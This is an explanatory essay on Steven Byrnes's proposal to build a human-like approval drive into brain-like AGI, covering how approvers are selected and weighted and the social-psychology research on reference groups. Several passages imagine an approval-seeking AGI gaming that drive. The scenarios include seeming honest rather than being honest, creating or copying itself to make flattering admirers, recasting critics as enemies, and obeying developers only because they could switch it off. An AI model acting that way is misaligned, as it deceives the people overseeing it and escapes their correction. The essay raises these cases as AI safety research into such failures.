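# Whose Approval Counts for an Approval-Driven AGI

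## What it means for an AGI to be rewarded by approval

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine that can learn and do roughly everything people can. An approval-driven AGI would be motivated partly by a drive for approval like the human one. The idea comes mostly from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who has spent years studying how human social instincts work and whether programmers could build something similar into an AGI. The idea is attractive because most people care what others think of them, which explains much of why they keep promises and follow rules even when nobody is watching.

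Approval always comes from somebody. Children want it from their parents, teenagers from their friends, and some adults from a gang or a guru. An AGI with the same drive would also need a way to decide whose approval counts, and it might choose beings who are easy to please.

### Reward functions and brain-like AGI

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring its actions. The agent acts, a piece of code called the reward function scores the result, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that tend to come before high scores become more frequent. For example, a programmer can train a chess program by scoring a win as plus one and a loss as minus one and letting it play millions of games, without programming in tactics such as protecting the queen.

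Byrnes thinks the brain works in much the same way. In *Social drives 1* (2025) he describes an innate human reward function with dozens of entries, under which pain counts as bad and eating when hungry counts as good. Reward here means a signal inside the brain. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, the reward is the signal that eating sets off, not the cheese. A desire, on his account, is a learned concept, such as world peace or a nap, that was active just before a reward arrived and now seems good as an end in itself. Because the brain never stops learning, a desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward. So reward keeps shaping the goals of an agent of this kind, but getting as much reward as possible needn't be one of them.

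A brain-like AGI would learn and plan using the same kinds of algorithms as the human brain. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts out nearly useless and gradually builds a model of the world and plans within it. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, stays mostly fixed through life and supplies the rewards that the learning subsystem learns from.

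No existing algorithm matches this exactly, but in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished* (2022), Byrnes names actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning as the closest in the respects that matter for safety. "Model-based" means that the agent predicts what an action will lead to before taking it. The actor proposes actions, the critic estimates how much reward each will bring, and the reward function corrects the critic when the estimate is wrong. Programmers can write any reward function they like into the source code. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes calls that choice by far the most important opportunity to influence what a brain-like AGI will want.

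All of this depends on whether large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will scale up to AGI. Byrnes doesn't expect them to, but many researchers disagree. The Asterisk essay concedes that if he is wrong, his model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

### From Zoe's smile to pride

Byrnes calls the human drive Approval Reward and introduces it with an example in his 2025 essay *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. Suppose a man is talking to a woman called Zoe, and they are paying attention to each other. His brain registers that she is a person and picks up how she seems to feel. He gets a positive reward if she seems pleased and a negative one if she seems annoyed. After enough encounters like this, he wants Zoe to like him and what he is doing.

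The man's reward counts as approval because Zoe is thinking about *him*. If she is happily watching a film and he is glad for her, Byrnes calls that Sympathy Reward. He thinks the same brain circuit produces both approval and sympathy rewards, and that both depend on the man seeing Zoe as a friend. If he sees her as an enemy, her misery pleases him and he wants to pick fights with her. Byrnes would leave these enemy versions out of an AGI, or turn them down very low. The size of the reward also varies with how much the encounter seems to matter.

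So far the reward has depended on Zoe being in the room. The drive is so pervasive because people can also get the reward just by thinking. Somebody makes a puzzling remark, and an hour later you realise it was a compliment and feel a glow. *Social drives 1* uses a spider to explain how this could work. Genes can wire up a detector for a large spider in plain view, but not for one that is probably behind the sofa, since nothing in the raw visual signal marks that situation. If the detector were the only source of punishment, closing your eyes would stop the punishment, and you would soon learn that spiders you can't see are harmless. Byrnes proposes that the brain also has learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. They predict from a person's thoughts when such a detector would fire, and these predictions can themselves set off real reward signals. In the Asterisk essay's social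 example, a scientist who blunders in front of a colleague he admires feels ashamed, although no circuit in his hypothalamus contains the concept "scientist" or "admired".

Real meetings with Zoe train the predictors. After that, imagining what she would think is enough to produce good or bad feelings. Imagining what other friends, celebrities, Jesus or cartoon characters would think has the same effect.

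Pride can develop from the same kind of reward. In the 2026 *Notes*, Byrnes describes Bob, whose friends all admire wine connoisseurs. When Bob talks about wine, his friends brighten, and he finds that rewarding. Later, alone with a bottle, he imagines how they would react, and it still feels good. Eventually he thinks of himself as a connoisseur and is proud of it. Byrnes suspects that rewards like these fire thousands of times a day in most people and help us stick to long plans. Someone saving for a car she will buy in three months gets some reward while she is still making the sacrifice, because she enjoys being the kind of person who saves and has probably told her friends about it.

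People can also become proud of something they already like, and in that case their liking determines whose approval counts. Suppose Bob loves the taste of wine, but none of his friends care about it. When he meets someone who talks about wine with enthusiasm, he gets excited too and starts to admire that person. Imagining that person's approval then makes him proud of his hobby.

Byrnes thinks pride of this sort is quite different from what ordinary reinforcement learning would produce. If a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, then according to Byrnes the robot would learn to want to be noticed following them, with "a sociopathic, deceptive, ruthless undercurrent", rather than become proud of following them. The button responds only to behaviour that somebody saw, whereas the human drive responds to what the person is thinking, including thoughts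 about his own motives, so a shabby motive can feel bad even when no one will ever find out. Byrnes calls reward functions that depend only on outward behaviour and results "behaviorist", and nearly all the ones in the research literature are of that kind.

### How far the idea has got

Byrnes is not the only source for the general claim that people find approval rewarding and keep track of it. USC Today reports a study combining behavioural experiments, brain imaging and computational models, in which people formed social ties partly by learning from rewards such as smiles and compliments and partly by tracking how much others valued them. The two usually go together, but not always. A theory of pride from evolutionary psychology supports a similar view. The UCSB Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Pride* starts from the observation that our foraging ancestors' survival depended on how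 much their group valued them, and treats the strength of the feeling as an estimate of an action's social consequences.

That supports the existence of the drive, but not the specific circuit Byrnes proposes, which he places in hypothesised cell groups of the hypothalamus that nobody has identified. The Asterisk essay, which is sympathetic to him, calls the theory "far from validated in its details". Byrnes has also changed his account. In *Social status part 2/2* he wrote more loosely of an innate "drive to feel liked / admired", and he now tells readers to read the *Social drives* posts instead of an older treatment, *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*.

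According to Byrnes, whether an AGI has Approval Reward by default depends on how people build it. Language models learn largely by imitating human writing, so they already show some behaviour typical of Approval Reward. Researchers disagree about whether that behaviour is genuine and would last in more powerful models, and Byrnes declines to take a side. He expects AGI to be built by reinforcement learning, and he is definite that such an AGI will have no Approval Reward unless programmers write it into the reward function. Nobody knows how to do that yet. Neuroscience hasn't established exactly how the mechanism works in humans, and an AGI wouldn't grow up in a human body, at human speed, among other people. Even if programmers had a working design, competition between developers might keep it out of the finished product.

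He wants to try because he otherwise expects an agent that pursues its goals with complete indifference to anyone in the way. Sympathy Reward alone wouldn't fix this, because an agent that only wanted people to feel good might end up "strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips", as he puts it in the *Notes*. Approval Reward discourages such behavior in humans, because most people would be ashamed to treat others that way.

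Byrnes doesn't present any of this as a solution. When a commenter on the *6 reasons* essay worried that an AGI might game its approval drive, he replied that he also had strong concerns, though he couldn't prove the idea must fail, and that he hoped he hadn't implied it was "definitely a great plan". By 2026 he was leaning away from the version in which an AGI simply seeks the approval of people its designers have picked. He thinks it would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, and would become an ordinary status-seeker. He currently favours a version in which the AGI starts out disliking confusion and grows proud of finding out the truth and sharing it, much as wine-loving Bob grew proud of his palate. Even so, he says the plan is "very very far short" of what would be needed.

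### A sum, and three ways to raise it

A simple formula helps in keeping track of what can go wrong:

reward = Σᵢ wᵢ × aᵢ

The index *i* runs over the approver set, which contains all the beings whose approval or disapproval enters the agent's reward. A gate determines what gets into the set, admitting people but not bacteria. For each approver, *a* is the agent's estimate of how that being feels about the agent, from −1 for contempt to +1 for delight. The weight *w* is how much that being's feelings count compared with anyone else's.

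This is an illustration, not anyone's established model. The closest thing in Byrnes is a footnote to the *Notes*, where he writes that he wants Zoe's approval in proportion to the physiological arousal that thoughts of her bring, so long as he sees her as a friend. That gives a weight multiplied by an approval, but it doesn't show that the brain adds up the results over everyone. It may well not, since people usually have only one or two others in mind at a time. The difference would matter in an AGI, because every extra admirer adds to a plain sum, while in an average a thousand identical admirers count for no more than one.

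Take an amateur pianist with three approvers. Her teacher has weight 3 and is rather disappointed in her (−0.5). Her best friend has weight 2 and quite likes her playing (+0.5). A neighbour has weight 1 and doesn't mind it (+0.2). The sum is −1.5 + 1.0 + 0.2, or −0.3. Here are some things she could do about it, with invented numbers:

| What she does | What changes in the formula | New sum |
|---|---|---|
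| Practises until the teacher is fairly pleased | Teacher's approval rises to +0.5 | 2.7 |
| Leaves for a teacher who praises everyone | A new approver (weight 3, approval +0.8) replaces the old one | 3.6 |
| Writes a story in which a great pianist admires her | An imaginary approver joins (weight 2, approval +1) | 1.7 |
| Decides that her teacher is out of touch | Teacher's weight falls from 3 to 0.5 | 0.95 |

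Only practising makes her a better pianist. Changing teachers is *choosing approvers*, which means switching from some existing approvers to others who approve more readily. It's the most familiar of these moves, and often sensible, since some teachers are too harsh.

*Creating approvers* means producing beings who approve, whether by building them, copying oneself or altering people who already exist. People do this in fiction when they write themselves into fan fiction and have the hero compliment them. Byrnes raises this example in the *Notes*, in an argument between an optimist and a pessimist who sit on his shoulders. The optimist says that wanting to look good in the eyes of a cartoon character can't lead anyone to brainwash the character, who doesn't exist. The pessimist mentions fan fiction, and the optimist replies that it's very uncommon. That may be true among people, but writing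 a novel is a slow way to get a compliment, and a machine that can run copies of itself has faster ways.

Deciding that the teacher is out of touch is *redefining approvers*, or changing the gate or the weights so that different beings count. A commenter on the *6 reasons* essay describes a more unusual case. They had deliberately replaced the abstract person whose approval they imagined with a fictional type of their own choosing. The commenter says they then began to feel pride in selfish acts, which had almost never happened before, and that the deaths of loved ones hardly affected them any more. This is one anonymous self-report, so it can't show how often this happens or even that the swap was the cause. But if the account is accurate, the commenter's rewards changed even though nobody around them had changed their mind about anything.

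The pianist could also cheat, say by passing off someone else's recording as her own. That would raise her teacher's approval without improving her playing. Cheating of this kind is a serious worry about any machine that seeks approval, but it doesn't change whose approval counts.

An agent rewarded by approval might work out that admirers are easy to make and deliberately make some. It might also drift toward easier approval gradually and without a plan, the way people find reasons to avoid whoever makes them feel bad. Byrnes thinks humans have a feedback loop in which approval shapes which desires a person endorses, and those desires change whom the person admires. He expects this loop to lock in human desires only mildly. He also expects an AGI to have more ways of modifying itself than humans do, so it might change more when it reflects on what it wants.

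## What makes one being's approval count more than another's

A compliment from a parrot does little for most people because a parrot isn't the kind of thing whose opinion of us matters, so the gate excludes it. A stranger on a bus passes the gate, but their compliment also does little because their opinion has only a small weight.

An AGI could fail to count humans as approvers at all, or it could give their approval too little weight. If it didn't count them, no amount of human anger or delight would change its reward. If it gave each person a tiny weight, everybody's disapproval at once might still add up to a noticeable effect, at least in an agent that sums over its approvers.

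### How a brain might pick out people

Byrnes gives his account of the gate in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Suppose Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute. You would feel something different if it were Fang. But you learned who Xiu and Fang are during your lifetime, and your brain stores that knowledge as unlabeled patterns of activity, so no gene can contain an instruction about Xiu.

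According to Byrnes, genes supply crude detectors for people in general. Humans react innately to faces, voices and the way people walk, much as mice react to the sight and smell of other mice. He proposes that all these detectors switch on a single signal, the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). Learned predictors then come to respond to thoughts of people, as they do to thoughts of spiders, so after a few meetings with Xiu, just thinking about her turns the flag on. While it is on, the brain briefly treats whatever feeling comes to mind as the other person's.

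Eye contact has a special role because a person who looks you in the eye is almost certainly thinking about you, while someone you hear in the next room may not know you exist. The same goes for someone in sunglasses who turns to face you, or who walks up and says "hey". So the circuit often fires when another person's pleasure or annoyance is about you. Byrnes thinks this is how a general sensitivity to other people's feelings turns into a wish for approval.

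He is much surer of the detectors than of the rest. Nearly all animals behave differently toward their own species, for instance when they mate, fight or raise young, so they must have some way of recognising its members. But he calls his sketches of particular social drives "oversimplified at best", and he can only guess where in the hypothalamus the flag might be. He suggests looking for it by finding the brain's face detector and following its outgoing connections.

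### Ignored humans and admired teddy bears

Crude detectors make mistakes. Goslings, for example, follow whatever conspicuous object they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. That object is almost always their mother, but if she is missing, they will follow a boot or a box instead (Byrnes, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, 2022).

In the *Notes*, Byrnes worries about two kinds of mistake in an AGI. A false negative excludes a being that ought to count, and an AGI that made this mistake about people might care as little about them as they do about bacteria. A false positive includes something that ought not to count, and the AGI might then spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. People make false positives too, and *Social drives 1* gives the example of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the company's language model LaMDA.

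These examples are about sympathy. Wrongly deciding that something counts could be worse with approval, because a teddy bear is never disappointed in anyone. An agent that counted teddy bears' approval could imagine a roomful of them approving of it.

What passes the human gate also varies between people and over time. Family members reliably pass and bacteria reliably don't, but flies and bees pass for some people and not for others. Byrnes notes that someone who thinks of bees as little machines may begin to care about them after reading a blog post or finding that their friends have started to care. He also speculates that realistic statues seemed alive to adults in the ancient Near East until a gradual change around 1300–800 BC, which would help explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their idols.

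One of Byrnes's readers asked whether an AGI might see humans the way humans see birds. We know that birds have preferences about food, territory and mates, but we don't care whether they approve of what we eat. Human approval wouldn't count at all for such an AGI. The reader also suggested that an AGI might instead see humans as a distant out-group, whose approval would count but be heavily discounted. Byrnes replied that answering the question would require a much more detailed design, since programmers would have various settings to adjust, some of them unlike anything in an animal brain.

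In an earlier exchange, Byrnes had imagined AGIs that cooperate as equals in a simulation and develop social instincts toward one another. He asked whether an AGI trained among humans with the same reward function would treat them as in-group, as out-group, or as things outside its social instincts. "I have no idea," he wrote, and he thought nobody could say in advance. The person he was arguing with didn't expect this problem if the simulation contained realistic humans, since people easily see minds in animals and even in inanimate objects. But seeing that something has a mind isn't enough, as the birds show. Byrnes pointed out that people sometimes relate to animals through their social instincts and sometimes don't, as on factory farms.

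Prejudice among humans seems more like giving outsiders' approval little weight than ignoring it entirely. One well-known psychological theory holds that people subtly dehumanise outsiders by denying them the emotions that are unique to humans. Enock, Tipper and Over (2021), in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution*, tested this in thirteen experiments with 1,690 participants and found no such denial. Participants did think outsiders had fewer kindly emotions and more hostile ones, which suggests they saw outsiders as worse people, or as enemies, but still as people. This evidence is indirect because the experiments didn't measure how much participants wanted outsiders' approval.

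### Admiration or high stakes

Byrnes has proposed two explanations of the weights. The first, in *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, is that we crave approval from people we admire. If Beth admires Tom, she finds it rewarding to imagine that he thinks well of her, and the reward grows with both how well he thinks of her and how much she admires him. So Tom's weight in Beth's sum is how much she admires him.

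This fits a lot of ordinary experience. Byrnes asks his readers to imagine the person they admire most looking them in the eye and saying "wow, I'm very impressed by you!" That could change their lives, but the same words from someone unimpressive might not even cheer them up.

Byrnes later changed his mind and settled on the rule in his footnote about Zoe, in which the weight of a person's approval depends on arousal, as long as we see that person as a friend. Arousal here means a burst of bodily alertness, with wider pupils and sweatier skin, which Byrnes takes as a sign of how high-stakes an interaction feels. In his example, he feels warmly toward both a boss and a neighbour, but conversations with the boss feel far more important, so he reacts more strongly to how she seems to feel.

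The two hypotheses can rank the same approvals differently, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose you admire your boss and your neighbour equally. Your boss is mildly pleased with you (+0.3), and your neighbour is delighted (+1). If weight depends on admiration, both have weight 1, so your neighbour's approval is worth more (1 against 0.3). If weight depends on stakes instead, and your boss has weight 4 while your neighbour has weight 1, your boss's mild approval is worth 1.2, which is more than your neighbour's 1.

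Byrnes also describes his nine-year-old, who craves impressing his parents "like a drug" and tries endlessly to make them laugh at his jokes. When a four-year-old who idolised him visited regularly, the boy hardly cared. Both hypotheses can explain this, since a nine-year-old neither admires a four-year-old nor has much at stake with one. But it shows that a devoted admirer's approval can matter very little to the person they admire.

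Stakes must depend on how important the approver *feels* to the person who wants the approval, not just on how useful the approver is. In *Symbol grounding*, Byrnes says he would be much happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that some obscure government bureaucrat did, even if the bureaucrat could do more to advance his goals. This makes the hypothesis hard to test unless somebody measures arousal separately, because otherwise we can explain almost any craving for approval afterwards by saying that the approver must have felt important.

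Many things can make a person seem important to us. Byrnes thinks we react innately to tall people, because they could beat us up, and learn to react to anyone who can strongly affect our lives. Admiring someone also makes them seem important, because if you admire Zoe and she spurns you, you lose something you enjoy and your self-esteem suffers. So the people we admire are often the same people who make us nervous, and the two hypotheses usually lead to the same predictions.

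If an AGI gave more weight to the approval of people it admired, it might come to admire the wrong people. If the weight depended instead on how much was at stake for the AGI, it might lose interest in people as it became more powerful. A boss gets our attention partly because she can fire us, and an AGI that nobody could fire, hurt or greatly help might have little at stake in its dealings with people. This is an inference from a theory about humans, and programmers might set an AGI's weights in some other way.

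### What brain scans can tell us

Hughes, Leong and colleagues (2018), in *Wanting to like*, studied whether praise is more rewarding when we like the person giving it. They recruited and photographed 22 single heterosexual men with an average age of about 20. The men believed that women taking part at other sites would rate the pictures. About a week later, each man lay in a brain scanner, looked at photographs of women, and rated how attracted he was to each one from 1 to 7. On most trials, he then saw a random number presented as the woman's rating of how attractive he was.

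Activity in the striatum, part of the brain's reward system, rose with the woman's rating only if the man had found her attractive. This supports the general idea of weights, since the same praise had different effects depending on who seemed to be giving it.

The result doesn't clearly favour the admiration hypothesis, because finding someone attractive isn't the same as admiring her. Byrnes explicitly excludes purely sexual liking from admiration. The stakes hypothesis also predicts this result, since a young single man probably finds attractive women exciting. The researchers didn't measure arousal, which might have helped to distinguish the two hypotheses. They also tested only 22 people, a number they chose by assuming a very large effect.

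Hughes and colleagues cite other studies in which cooperating or connecting with friends produced more reward-related brain activity than doing so with strangers, and in which the rewards shrank or disappeared with disliked people. These findings also fit the admiration hypothesis, but they don't rule out the stakes hypothesis, because friends tend to matter more to us than strangers and the stakes hypothesis already makes an exception for enemies. A sharper test would use people whom the participants find intimidating but don't especially admire, and people they admire but find calming, and would record pupil size along with brain activity.

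Byrnes mentions another possible test, which he hasn't carried out. Some people, perhaps including many extraverts and thrill-seekers, are hard to arouse. They might barely react to someone in the corner of their eye but still react to eye contact, which usually means the other person is thinking about them. Their wish for approval should therefore be strong relative to their compassion. He doesn't consider this a strong prediction, because many other things affect personality.

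The men in the scanner also rated every woman a second time. A high rating from a woman made them like her more if they had already liked her, and less if they hadn't. If an AGI's weights changed in the same way, it would grow more attached to favourites who praised it and less attached to anyone else who did. But this was one short session with strangers in photographs, so it doesn't show how far the process would go.

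### Friends, enemies and critics

On Byrnes's current account, stakes determine only how strongly we react to someone. A separate setting, which he calls the "friend (+) vs enemy (–) parameter", determines whether we treat them as a friend or an enemy. At slightly negative values we hate the other person, and at very negative values we want to attack them right now. If your boss became your enemy, she would still be high-stakes, but her weight would turn negative and annoying her would feel good.

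Byrnes says that how the brain sets this parameter is "still a mystery" to him, in a note he added to *Valence & Liking / Admiring* in June 2026. He suspects that people who bring us good things move toward "friend", even if all they do is give us food when we're hungry. In a comment on *Social drives 2* (2025), he gives an example of someone moving toward "enemy". Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents have to choose one. Beth's pleas for sushi threaten to spoil Alice's evening, so Beth moves toward "enemy" in Alice's brain.

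That could cause trouble in an approval-driven agent, because criticism is unpleasant too. An agent that worked like Alice might start to see a persistent critic as an enemy, and then the criticism would no longer hurt.

A reader of *Social drives 1* doubted that a friend-or-enemy scale could capture how people feel. You can dislike a competitor and still admire her courage, or feel compassion for a wounded enemy soldier. Byrnes replied to a similar point about "frenemies" that we flip rapidly between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy, depending on what we're paying attention to about them. He imagines two groups of brain cells, which nobody has found, that suppress each other as the cells for hunger and fullness do.

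If that's right, the same person can count for us or against us depending on what we have in mind, which we partly control. *Social drives 1* describes five ways to avoid feeling sympathy for someone who is suffering, and Byrnes thinks people use all of them to spare themselves discomfort. Since he attributes sympathy and approval to the same circuit, the same methods should work against disapproval too.

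An actor whose new play gets terrible reviews can leave the reviewers out of the sum by avoiding thinking about them or by thinking of them as machines for producing copy. He can change the weight of their approval by deciding that they are out to get him or that they are nobodies. Or he can change his estimate of their approval by convincing himself that they secretly loved the play.

Byrnes suggests that programmers might permanently set an AGI's parameter to "friend", but that would rule out only one of the actor's five excuses.

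### Admiring people who like what you like

What someone already enjoys can also affect whose approval they want, as it did for Bob when he came to admire a fellow wine lover. Byrnes calls this way of becoming proud of an interest "desire-first". The "person-first" way is for Bob to take up wine because his friends admire connoisseurs. Byrnes sees the two as ends of a spectrum.

He used to think the person-first route could work by association: if you adore Alice and she skateboards, skateboarding starts to seem good. He has since dropped this idea, because your brain would soon learn that skateboarding by yourself doesn't bring the pleasure you get from watching Alice skateboard. The thought that Alice would approve can keep you skateboarding, though. So the person-first route explains how we pick up interests from people who already count, but not why those people count.

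The desire-first route can explain some of that, because Bob's excitement about wine turns into admiration for whoever shares it. It also fits the stakes hypothesis. A footnote to the *Notes* suggests that if Zoe often talks about something that someone finds exciting, this should add to the arousal they associate with her, and so to how much they want her approval.

He suspects there is a second mechanism, in which thoughts about our own pleasure get mixed up with thoughts about other people's. He originally attributed this to the mistaken assumption that others like what we like. A very intelligent AGI would soon correct that mistake, and the effect would disappear. He now leans toward a version that doesn't depend on a false belief and so could last, but he says he is still quite uncertain about the details.

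Either mechanism could draw an agent toward whoever shares its interests. Suppose an AGI's reward function makes puzzles exciting, and two people talk to it every day. One is a mathematician who brings it hard problems, and the other is a retired bus driver who wants help with his pension forms. The AGI regards both as friends, and both are grateful. But the mathematician's visits are more exciting, so her gratitude counts for more, and the AGI begins to imagine what she would think of its other work. She is also easier to please, because a clever solution that delights her means nothing to the bus driver. She therefore approves of the AGI more, and her approval carries more weight, although nobody decided that mathematicians should matter more.

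An agent may be drawn in this way to people who don't flatter it. If it loves puzzles because it hates being confused, it might prefer people who point out its mistakes, but if it just loves being clever, it might prefer people who are easily impressed.

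## Reference groups and how people choose whose judgment to use

A reference group is a real or imagined group whose standards a person uses to judge themselves. Herbert Hyman, an American social psychologist, introduced the term in *The Psychology of Status* (1942), for which he interviewed people and asked whom they compared themselves with when they ranked their own standing. In a later encyclopedia article, *Reference Groups*, Hyman explains why the idea was needed. People often take their attitudes from the groups they belong to, as social scientists had assumed, but this doesn't explain upper-class revolutionaries or workers who vote Tory. Their behaviour makes more sense if they are judging themselves by another group's standards.

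### Members, audiences and reference groups

In 1952 the psychologist Harold Kelley pointed out that people use reference groups in two ways. A nurse may decide whether she is well paid by looking at what other nurses earn, and decide how to treat a rude patient by thinking about what her church teaches. The other nurses are her comparative reference group, and the church is her normative one. Approvers are more like the normative kind, since you can compare your salary with a stranger's without caring what the stranger thinks of you.

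People needn't belong to their reference group. The sociologists Robert Merton and Alice Kitt described in 1950 how people who hope to join a group often take on its values in advance, as when a law student starts talking like a judge. People can also belong to a group without caring about its standards, and the group may still get them to behave by rewarding and punishing them. Hyman therefore hypothesizes that the attitude someone expresses reflects the group they belong to, while the attitude they hold reflects their reference group. For example, a conscript who despises the army still salutes. In the same way, an AGI might do whatever its developers wanted because they could switch it off, while craving someone else's approval.

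A reference group also differs from an audience. The sociologist Charles Cooley, quoted in Kuhn (1964), wrote that our idea of ourselves comes from imagining how we appear to another person, imagining that person's judgment, and feeling something like pride or mortification. That is close to what Byrnes means by Approval Reward. But people can enjoy a crowd's reaction without adopting its standards. A comedian wants his audience to laugh, but he may judge a joke by what other comedians would think of it. Both groups are approvers, but only the other comedians are his reference group. If the audience laughs hard at a joke those comedians would look down on, he can enjoy the laughter and still be a little ashamed.

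The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani argued in 1955 that a reference group is a perspective from which someone sees the world. On his definition the group can be "real or imagined, envied or despised", so it could consist of people who are dead or not yet born. Hyman points out that groups like these never correct anyone who misjudges the group's standards. For example, a novelist whose books don't sell can decide that readers in 2150 will love them, and those readers can't correct the novelist.

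### Bennington College in the 1930s

The classic study of reference groups took place at Bennington, a new women's college in rural Vermont. Theodore Newcomb joined the faculty in 1934, in the middle of the Depression, and taught the daughters of rich and often deeply conservative families. *Theodore Mead Newcomb* (Converse, 1994) recounts how he came to see the college as a natural experiment. Each class seemed to leave with quite different politics than it had arrived with, and he wanted to know who changed, who resisted and why.

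Newcomb followed the students through college, testing them repeatedly and interviewing them about how they saw the college community. Their views became steadily more liberal with each year of study. This happened whichever year the women had entered, according to a class blog's 2008 reading notes on *Political Attitudes over the Lifespan*, a 1991 book by Duane Alwin, Ronald Cohen and Newcomb. Newcomb didn't think the trend was explained by conservative students dropping out more often, which would have made the older classes look more liberal even if nobody had changed her mind.

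The students who changed most were the most involved in college life and the most respected by their classmates. According to a dictionary entry reproduced alongside Hyman's article, Newcomb also described them as independent of their parents, socially confident and able to change their habits. So students who kept judging themselves by their families' standards were probably, in general, more dependent on their parents and less comfortable at the college.

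It's hard to say whether the students' social position shaped their views or their views shaped their social position. Liberal students were more likely to be leaders, and students tended to count liberal classmates as closer friends. A shy conservative might therefore have kept her family's views because she had little approval to gain at the college, or she might have had few friends because of her views. Ruth Hartley, who later studied how students at a much larger college came to adopt it as a reference group, found that they did so more readily if its values seemed close to their own. Hyman concluded that some of the apparent influence of reference groups comes from people choosing groups that match values they already have. That can't fully account for Bennington, where Newcomb saw the same women change over several years, but it may help explain why some changed more than others.

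The college also changed the politics of fewer women than people usually suggest. According to the reading notes, 60% of the women with conservative parents stayed Republican, and 90% of those from liberal families stayed liberal. These figures are second-hand, and a woman could have become more liberal without leaving her parents' party. Still, if the figures are roughly right, most of the women from conservative families kept their parents' party even after years in a small, close community with a uniformly non-conservative faculty.

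Newcomb went back to the same women around 1960, when they were middle-aged. Their views had changed very little since college, and according to Converse this was as true of the converts as of the women who had arrived liberal. The political psychologist David Sears, whose 1990 paper the class blog also summarises, noted that an attitude can last because a person resists pressure to change it or because nobody applies any pressure. Some of the women may have kept Bennington's standards for twenty years among people who opposed them, while others may have lived among people who agreed with them.

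### What decides the choice

In 1954 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people compare themselves with others whose ability is close to their own. A club runner learns little about her running by losing to an Olympic champion or beating a small child. Hyman illustrates this with the Amba of East Africa, who worked for Europeans for much less than they charged employers from another tribe. They explained that Europeans were already so rich that getting a bit richer made no difference to the Amba's relative standing. The other tribe was close enough to them in wealth for its gains to affect that standing.

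Similarity limits whom people compare themselves with, but it doesn't determine whether they choose someone above or below them. Comparing downward protects self-esteem. In studies reviewed by Falk and Knell, two economists whose paper is discussed below, people felt better after comparing themselves with someone worse off, and seriously ill patients often used such comparisons to cope. Comparing upward hurts more, but it can improve performance. In laboratory experiments, participants performed a task better when someone more skilled at it was in the room.

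Martin Patchen, who studied industrial workers in 1961, found that comparing their wages with those of better-paid people didn't necessarily make workers unhappy. The gap seemed fair to them if the better-paid man was older or had more education, but they resented it if he was equally qualified.

People sometimes compare themselves with whoever is hard to ignore, even if it does them no good. Samuel Stouffer's study of American soldiers in the Second World War found that some of the more advantaged soldiers felt deprived because they compared themselves with others who were even better off. Hyman suspects that the way the army was organised made those better-off soldiers conspicuous to everyone. Similarly, a girl who was top of her village class may start to think she is bad at maths after winning a place at a selective school, because she now sits next to the best mathematicians in the county.

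People may also want the truth. A patient deciding whether to have an operation would rather have a good surgeon's opinion than a friend's, even if she dislikes the surgeon. Hyman thought people might choose a reference group for its expertise without feeling any bond with it, though he knew of no systematic research on the question. Using someone's judgment this way is different from wanting their approval, so an AGI could consult human experts about everything and still not care what they thought of it.

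### Choosing the Joneses

Keeping up with the Joneses means trying to live as well as the neighbours. Economists who model this usually assume that people can't choose whom they compare themselves with. In *Choosing the Joneses*, Falk and Knell (2004) assume that people have some choice, and ask whom they would pick if they wanted both to feel good and to do well.

In the model, a person with ability *a* puts in effort *e*, between 0 and 1, and achieves *c* = *a* × *e*. She measures her achievement against a standard *r*:

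r = (1 − q)x + qg

Here *x* is a standard that circumstances impose on her, such as her parents' expectations, and *g* is one she chooses. The number *q* says how much of the total is up to her. If *q* is 0 she has no choice, and if it is 1 she has complete freedom. She then chooses *e* and *g* to make this as large as possible:

u = α ln(c − θr) + β(1 − δ) ln(1 − e) + θqβδ ln(g)

The first term is her satisfaction with what she achieves. A higher standard reduces it, and θ measures how much such comparisons matter to her. The second term is the burden of effort, which grows as she works harder. The third is the benefit of aiming high. Falk and Knell assume that hard work feels less painful when it serves an ambitious goal, and δ measures the strength of this effect. α and β set how much achievement and effort matter overall.

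A low standard helps the first term and a high one helps the third, so she looks for a compromise. The solution is

g = βδ[a − θ(1 − q)x] / [α + β(1 − δ) + θqβδ]

The chosen standard rises with ability. Take two students, with α = 1, β = 2, the other three parameters at one half, and an imposed standard of 4 (all invented numbers):

| | Ability | Chosen standard | Total standard | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
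| Weaker student | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Stronger student | 19 | 8 | 6 | 11 |

The stronger student can aim higher without falling painfully short because she will achieve more. People therefore end up comparing themselves with others of roughly their own level, which gives a reason for Festinger's principle.

This result depends heavily on the motive to improve. If δ is 0, so that aiming high brings no benefit, both students choose a standard of 0, the lowest the model allows. When people in the model care more about comparisons (a higher θ), they work harder and achieve more, but they also choose lower standards to protect themselves.

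Falk and Knell tested the main prediction on 255 students in Zurich. They measured ability by school-leaving grades and asked the students what grade they were aiming for in their final university exam. Swiss grades run from 1 to 6. The average student had got 4.77 at school and was aiming for 4.80. Students with better school grades aimed higher, even after the researchers controlled for things like sex, age and subject. About 80% agreed that high goals made them try harder.

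That fits the model, but it is a weak test of whether people choose whom to compare themselves with, because the students weren't comparing themselves with anybody. Someone who got 5.5 at school may aim for 5.5 at university because she is used to that sort of grade. Falk and Knell acknowledge that a theory based on habit can explain some of the same facts. They prefer their own theory because in it people take an active part in setting their standards, but the survey can't show that the students did so.

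### How much of it is choice

The idea of a reference group can easily explain too much. We can say that a Bennington student who becomes liberal used the college as her reference group, and that one who stays conservative used her family. Neither statement explains anything unless somebody identified the student's reference group without looking at her politics.

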